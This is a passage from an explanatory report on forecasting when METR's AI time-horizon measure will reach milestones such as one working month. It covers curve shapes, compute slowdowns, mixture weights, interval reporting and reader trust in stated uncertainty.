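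Later measurements soon contradicted the single S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of about 138 minutes, so the ceiling could not have been much above four and a half hours. Using the higher value that METR's enlarged suite gives GPT-5 raises the ceiling to about seven hours. METR's 2026 readings for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol are well above that, and for Mythos Preview even the lower end of the interval is above the ceiling. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the projection first among forecasts that called a plateau too early, ahead of repeated predictions that growth in solar power was about to level off.

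The two-part curve followed METR's projection until about July 2026, then flattened. If that projection assumes one doubling every 207 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it put the horizon at about five hours by July 2026. The 2026 readings were already well above that, so the curve was also too low before it flattened.

These failures rule out particular ceilings but are little evidence for or against a higher one. Kwa and colleagues had considered a logistic curve and rejected it because its early part looks almost exactly like an exponential, which makes it practically impossible to predict when, or whether, the trend will flatten. The 2026 readings can't resolve this either, because they are too close to the upper limit of what METR's task suite can measure.

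### A slowdown in computing power

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that growth could slow whatever the shape of past data, because developers have raised their spending on computing power very quickly and may not be able to keep doing so.

In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms in turn come from experiments, which also need compute. If compute grows at a steady rate, the model implies that algorithms soon improve at a rate proportional to it, and therefore

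growth rate of the horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon and so double its doubling time. This link between compute and horizon can be checked within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose models differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. The logarithm of the horizon rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude, although it levelled off slightly at the top.

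One forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending, under which compute keeps growing at about the past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI with a one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than it would on the trend. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the growth towards them happens after the slowdown. If the levelling-off at the top is real, the delays are even longer, and a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

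The forecast assumes that compute is the bottleneck in research. This excludes a feedback loop in which AI systems improve algorithms fast enough to make up for scarce hardware. Adding human researchers changes the result only slightly: halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Having AI do the researchers' work could have a much larger effect.

METR's newer readings can't be used to test a future slowdown, but they are one to two doublings above the old trend. Faster growth brings AI closer to a milestone before a slowdown begins, so the slowdown delays the milestone less. In the running example, AI reaches a working month in September 2027, before the growth rate halves in January 2028, so there is no delay. With the slower doubling time of 196.5 days, measured since 2019, the same slowdown would move the date from July 2028 to February 2029. Even at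 the faster pace, it would move the date for 125 work-years from June 2031 to November 2034.

### Combining several shapes

A forecaster can give a separate interval for each curve, as in the table from the Bayesian reanalysis, or combine them in a mixture. To build one, the forecaster gives each curve a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and averages the probabilities of having reached the milestone by each date:

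P(milestone by date t) = w₁ × P₁(t) + w₂ × P₂(t) + …

In a simulation, the forecaster picks a curve at random in each round, as with the fit windows earlier.

As a small example, the table shows mixtures of the date distributions from the linear and quadratic curves for 125 years, using three sets of weights. Two half-normal curves, joined at Moss's average date and stretched to match his interval, approximate each distribution.

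| Weight on linear / quadratic | Early end (2.5%) | Median | Late end (97.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | December 2028 | March 2032 | September 2033 |
| 50% / 50% | October 2028 | September 2031 | August 2033 |
| 30% / 70% | August 2028 | August 2030 | June 2033 |

The ends of the range move by only a few months, while the median moves by 19 months. With equal weights, the median of September 2031 is also a poor summary, because a date near it is unlikely under either curve. The linear curve gives a 6% chance of reaching the milestone by then, and the quadratic curve gives about 94%.

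Averaging the ends of the two intervals does not give a 95% interval for the equal mixture. The averaged range runs from about the start of 2030 to the start of 2033, which leaves out half the probability under the quadratic curve. Under the mixture, it would contain the date only about 62% of the time.

A curve that levels off below the milestone has a larger effect on the range. If it gets more than 2.5% of the weight, the 95% range has no late end. If it gets 10% and the other two curves get 45% each, the median moves only from September to December 2031. The forecaster can state the 10% chance that AI never reaches the milestone separately, then give a range of dates that applies if it does.

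### Where the weights come from

Stacking sets the weight of each curve by finding the mixture that best predicts results left out of the fit. In a follow-up to the Bayesian reanalysis, Korenblit added a curve made of two straight lines that meet at a bend in early 2024, and it received 64% of the stacking weight.

The omitted results come from the same years as the rest, so a curve can predict them well and still be wrong about 2029. Small differences in score can also produce extreme weights. If the weights were proportional to the exponential of the predictive score, as in one simple scheme, a 6-point lead would favour the best curve over the worst by about 400 to 1, although Moss considers them tied. A fairer test would fit each curve to systems released before a certain date and score it on later ones, but METR's series allows few independent tests of that kind.

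The rest has to come from judgement. A forecaster can weigh arguments about causes, such as AI speeding up research or compute running short, and look at how often similar trends elsewhere bent or flattened. Equal weights are no more neutral than weights chosen by judgement, because they depend on which curves the forecaster includes. With a line, a quadratic and an upward-bending power law, equal weighting gives two thirds of the probability to faster-than-exponential growth because two of the three curves have that shape.

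The weights should also depend on the milestone. A slowdown in compute from 2028 should get little weight in a forecast for 2027 and much more in one for 2032.

New measurements will improve the weights only slowly. In the running example, an exponential and a curve with d = 0.9 differ by 0.4 doublings at the end of 2026, which is less than the usual error in a single system's horizon. By the end of 2027 the gap is 2.5 doublings, which METR could detect if its suite had long enough tasks. But both curves will already have passed one working month by then.

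## Reporting a wide interval from a single trend

A forecaster who has weighed the errors, the shocks and the possible curves has a distribution of dates, but most readers will see only a sentence or two about it, so details that seem obvious to the forecaster get lost. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) plots many researchers' forecasts as 80% ranges, but it relies on guesses or extrapolation because the researchers used such different kinds of interval. Figures below without a cited source are this report's own calculations.

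### What to publish

The table lists what a forecast needs, with the running example filled in.

| Item | Running example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone as a measured level | 50% time horizon of 167 hours on METR's task suite | Could two people with the same results disagree about whether AI has reached it? |
| Data and fit window | METR's January 2026 table, models since 2023, starting from 320 minutes on 24 November 2025 | Do these inputs reproduce the median? |
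| Median, 10th and 90th percentiles, if growth continues | September 2027; January 2027 and November 2028 | Does the forecaster name the percentiles? |
| Probability by named dates | 7% by the end of 2026, 60% by the end of 2027, 83% by the end of 2028 | Do they agree with the percentiles? |
| Probability of no crossing | 10% by the end of 2035 | If it is zero, does that come from evidence or from the model's assumptions? |
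| What the interval leaves out | Lasting changes in the doubling time; errors in the listed lengths of long tasks | Could an omission change a decision? |

The percentiles come from the earlier calculation with yearly shocks of one doubling, using an 80% interval instead of a 95% one. That model gives the trend less than one chance in 2,000 of staying below 167 hours until 2036, which is far too confident. The 10% is a judgement, added to allow for a trend that levels off too early. The probabilities by named dates include it, so the model's 67% by the end of 2027, for example, becomes 60% (90% of 67%).

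The 10th and 90th percentiles are safer to publish than the ends of a 95% range because they depend less on untestable assumptions. If the yearly noise is 2.15 doublings rather than 0.5, the 90th percentile moves from March 2028 to March 2032, while the late end of the 95% range moves from July 2028 to about 2062.

### Why not a mean with a plus-or-minus

In the running example, the 10th percentile is 232 days before the median and the 90th is 427 days after it, so a single plus-or-minus figure can't describe the interval. The mean also may not be finite, as described earlier.

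Quantiles are more robust, though not perfectly so. Including the 10% chance of a stall moves the median from early September to about 10 October 2027 and the 10th percentile by nine days. The 90th percentile no longer has a date, so the table gives percentiles that apply if growth continues and lists the chance of a stall separately.

Very lopsided ranges can look like mistakes. Sentinel, a forecasting group, published a median of 12 August 2026 for the end of US hostilities with Iran if the US sent in more than 1,000 troops. The 80% range ran from 24 May 2026 to 3 June 2030, starting less than three months before the median and ending almost four years after it. A reader seems to have questioned the dates, and someone replied that the last one really was in 2030. A brief explanation of why the late side is so long would have helped.

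### The condition belongs in the same sentence

The range "January 2027 to November 2028" has an 80% chance of containing the crossover date only if growth continues. With a 10% chance of a stall, that probability falls to 72%. Someone who copies the range into a slide will probably leave out a caveat in the next paragraph, which makes the forecast look more certain than the forecaster intended. If the condition is in the same sentence as the range, they would have to delete it deliberately.

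*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, attaches the condition to its forecasts, which are "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". Sentinel gave a second date for Iran, 30 May 2026, for the case in which the US did not send the troops. By contrast, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) state in the introduction to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that their analysis largely assumes continued investment and improvement. A reader who sees only the numbers would miss that assumption.

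A date that assumes a trend will continue can be years away from what people expect overall, so a reader who takes it for an overall forecast can be misled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey that asked a panel when METR's 80% time horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) said 2028. The best 80% horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Extending that at 130.8 days per doubling gives early March 2027, and the slower long-run doubling time of 196.5 days gives August 2027. The experts may have expected a slowdown or given the trend little weight.

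### From a conditional date to an unconditional one

In the same survey, panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happened. The median probability among experts was 80%. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

It is easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but the 50% applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. For a single person with these views, the overall chance is

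P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

In the same way, the chance is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. This person therefore gives AGI a 50% chance by some year later than 2050. It is the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That year is about 2057, halfway between the 50% and 75% points.

The 40% figure is only a rough guide for the panel, because the two medians may come from different people. The table shows an invented panel of three with the same medians.

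| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panelist | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Second panelist | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Third panelist | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median panelist's overall chance is 27%. The error can also go the other way. If the three pairs of answers were 95% and 50%, 80% and 40%, and 70% and 90%, the medians would again be 80% and 50%, but the median overall chance would be 48%. Multiplying the medians gives the exact median overall chance if panelists who are more confident about the first question are also more confident about the second, because one person then has the middle answer to both.

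The right order is to multiply each person's two answers and then take the median, or the average for a pooled probability. This requires the individual answers. The panel's working paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), has an appendix on estimating pooled distributions.

The wording of the AGI question matters too, because the panelists were forecasting what most of the panel would say. A panelist could expect AGI in 2045 but not expect most of the panel to agree it had arrived until 2050. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* raises a similar problem with another of the panel's questions, where the organisers reported the answers as if they were to a different question. It recommends asking about AI progress directly, in separate questions that can be scored. The organisers corrected the wording but maintained that their main findings were unaffected.

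### The measured milestone and the real event

Most people who ask when AI will reach a 167-hour time horizon want to know when it will do jobs that take a person a month. The interval covers only the date when the time horizon METR measures reaches 167 hours. It doesn't include uncertainty about what that would mean for employment.

There are good reasons to doubt that the two dates coincide. METR points out in its January note that most months-long work requires collaboration, while its suite has no tasks involving repeated exchanges with a person. A three-year horizon therefore leaves undefined whether an AI could do a three-year project alone or would need the usual feedback from a manager. A 50% success rate is also far too low for some work. According to the note, certain tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and measuring a 99% horizon would require about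 300 highly diverse tasks at each length.

Doubling the horizon doesn't halve the human work either, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, which take longer to fix.

Forecasters can agree about the milestone and disagree by decades about the event. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. In the survey it analyses, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. Good forecasts of benchmark scores therefore don't show who is right about the event.

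A vague definition can cause the same problem. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an AI could easily meet the definition of AGI used on the forecasting site Metaculus without being able to do most remote jobs.

The forecaster should give this doubt its own number. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assesses the two steps separately. It considers 80% reliability on one-month tasks by the start of 2028 unlikely, and considers it unlikely that full automation of AI research would follow in time even if that happens.

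In the running example, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that an AI with a 167-hour horizon could immediately take over most month-long software jobs. The chance that AI reaches that horizon by the end of 2027 and can take over those jobs is then 40% of 60%, or 24%. AI could also take over the jobs without reaching the horizon, perhaps because AI companies reorganise the work into shorter pieces. If the forecaster gives that a 5% chance when the trend has not reached 167 hours, the total is 26%. The 40% and 5% are invented, but a reader who disagrees with either can replace it and keep the rest of the forecast.

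### Which errors make the range wide

A table of contributions shows what contributes to the interval's width. Each effect in days is one standard deviation at the median date, unless the row gives a scenario.

| Source of error | Size | Effect on the date | Included in the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 0.54 doublings | 71 days | Yes |
| Growth rate, because of past shocks | 0.61 doublings a year | 142 days | Yes |
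| Future shocks | 1 doubling in a year (assumed) | 175 days | Yes |
| All three combined | | 236 days | |
| Growth levels off below 167 hours | 10% (judgement) | No crossing | Stated separately |
| Each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the last | Scenario | 117 days earlier or 142 later | No |
| Different conventions for human task times | A factor of 1.25 | 42 days | No, METR's conventions define the milestone |
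| An AI at 167 hours can't do month-long jobs | Judgement | Not a change in the crossover date | No, needs its own statement |

Removing the error in the starting level would reduce the combined effect only from 236 days to 225, so measuring Claude Opus 4.5 more precisely would barely improve this forecast. Better evidence about the size of yearly shocks would help much more. A forecaster who combines several curves in a mixture should move the row about changing doubling times into the range.

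### A model report and a poor one

The whole example fits into a short paragraph:

METR's 50% time horizon should reach 167 hours (one working month) in September 2027 if it keeps growing at its pace since 2023, with yearly shocks of about one doubling. That date is the median, and the 10th to 90th percentile range is January 2027 to November 2028. The forecast uses METR's January 2026 data and starts from 320 minutes in November 2025. After allowing for a 10% chance that the horizon stays below 167 hours through 2035, the probability of reaching it is 7% by the end of 2026, 60% by the end of 2027 and 83% by the end of 2028. The range doesn't account for lasting changes in the doubling time or errors in the lengths of long tasks, and the forecast doesn't cover when month-long jobs will be automated.

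These inputs are old, so this is a pattern to copy and not a current forecast. A poor version might read:

> AI will be doing month-long jobs by September 2027, plus or minus ten months, although there is some uncertainty about the exact date.

Most seriously, the sentence replaces a score on METR's tasks with the automation of jobs. It also omits the 50% success rate, the data, the condition that growth continues, and the probability that the crossing never happens. Readers can't tell whether "plus or minus ten months" means one standard deviation, an 80% range or a 95% range.

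Ten months is the right half-width for an 80% range if we treat the errors as symmetric. But the resulting range, November 2026 to July 2028, begins ten weeks too early and ends four months too early, and the vague remark at the end doesn't correct either date.

### Does a very wide interval say anything?

When a forecast gives a range of several years, readers may complain that the forecaster knows nothing, and sometimes the complaint is fair. If a company would do the same thing whether the crossing came in 2027 or 2035, the interval is useless for that decision. A forecaster can also make a range so wide that no outcome could prove it wrong, which is why scoring rules penalise width.

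But many decisions depend on only one end of the range. Suppose a safety agency can build a testing programme now at cost c, and being without one when the trend crosses 167 hours would cost it L. If the programme would prevent that loss, building it pays when

probability of crossing before the programme would otherwise be ready > c/L

If the loss is 20 times the cost, the threshold is 5%. Suppose an agency that waits could not be ready before the end of 2026. Under the narrow range based only on METR's published intervals, the chance of a crossing by then is below 1%, so the agency would wait. Under the wider forecast, it is 7%, so the agency would start now. The agency's decision is the same whether the late tail ends in 2029 or 2040, although the difference could matter a great deal to someone financing a data centre over ten years.

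People can disagree, however, about how the harm of preparing too late compares with that of preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues set out both sides in a policy report drafted mostly by language models and checked and revised by researchers. If preparation comes too late, dangerous capabilities could arrive before safeguards do, while early preparation mostly builds expertise and testing capacity that would be useful anyway. Against this, money spent on speculative scenarios isn't available for present problems, badly designed rules favour large incumbents, and nobody can measure how much research precaution prevents. Sarma and colleagues also warn that an argument from catastrophic tail risks can justify almost any amount of precaution.

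They recommend actions that are useful across many dates, and advise decision-makers not to rely heavily on predictions of specific years. For dangerous capabilities, they would still plan for the shorter plausible timelines. That seems a reasonable use of a wide interval if the early tail is given a probability, because a 7% chance can be enough to justify a modest programme but far too small to justify a very expensive one.

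### How readers respond to stated uncertainty

Forecasters sometimes hide a wide range because they fear that readers will stop trusting them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that tested this fear. In one, each person read an estimate of UK unemployment, India's tiger population or the rise in global temperature. Some also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 for the unemployment estimate of 1,484,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

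Average trust in the number across the three topics, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.52 without any uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Only the drop with the vague sentence was statistically significant. Across the four online experiments, though, the range lowered trust slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the sentence. In the fifth experiment, readers of an article on the BBC News website saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, either alone or with the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range made the figure seem less certain but did not measurably reduce trust in it or in the statisticians.

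In one experiment, a plus-or-minus figure reduced trust in the number, but a range around the estimate did not. A later experiment found no significant drop in trust with either format. The word "estimated" alone did not make people see the number as uncertain.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested how ranges affect trust in numbers, including forecasts. In the first study, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, adding a range to a COVID-19 hospitalisation figure slightly reduced the figure's perceived trustworthiness but did not significantly reduce that of its source. In the second, with 2,309 people in the UK, some participants read a forecast of 591 deaths a day with a lopsided range from 371 to 1,081. The ranges in that study caused no significant loss of trust. Stating only that there was "some uncertainty"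 made the numbers seem less trustworthy, so Kerr and colleagues advise giving a numerical range where possible.

However, when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly. In the UK forecast, adding the lopsided range had no detectable effect on perceived uncertainty. Readers without context probably can't tell a wide range from a narrow one, which is a good reason to also publish probabilities by named dates. Readers can understand "7% by the end of 2026" without knowing what a normal range looks like. None of these experiments used a range of dates spanning years or a chance that the event never happens, and they measured trust more than understanding.

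### When a new measurement should change the report

A forecaster can rerun the calculation whenever METR publishes a result, but most results should barely change the forecast. How much a result matters depends on how far it falls from the predicted value, relative to the combined error of the forecast and the measurement. The running example predicted 7.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Combining the level error, the shocks and the uncertainty of the new measurement gives a standard deviation of about 1.2 doublings. The measured 12 hours was 0.6 doublings above the prediction, or half a standard deviation, which is no reason for alarm. A single reading of around 39 hours would have been outside the 95% range, and the forecaster should then have checked the measurement.

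Several readings in a row on the same side of the prediction are a reason to refit the trend. A correction to METR's method, like the one in March 2026, requires a new report immediately, because the old starting level is no longer on the current scale. The new report should show how much of the change comes from the correction, so that readers don't mistake that part for evidence about AI progress.

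The absence of a crossing is also evidence. If the trend has not reached 167 hours by the end of 2027, the probability of a stall rises from 10% to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.33) = 25%

where 0.33 is the chance that a continuing trend would still be below the milestone. A year later it would be 58%. This works only if METR's suite has tasks long enough to detect a crossing.

Every report needs a cutoff date for its data, because a forecast can become outdated within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results page at 3 hours 6 minutes.

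The old forecast should stay available beside the new one. The AI Futures Project does this in part by comparing events with its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, it judged that events were moving about 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario had predicted.

Changing a forecast is different from changing a policy. Sarma and colleagues suggest reviewing any plan based on long timelines if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own. But they advise against automatic responses, because people rarely agree on what a threshold means when AI crosses it.
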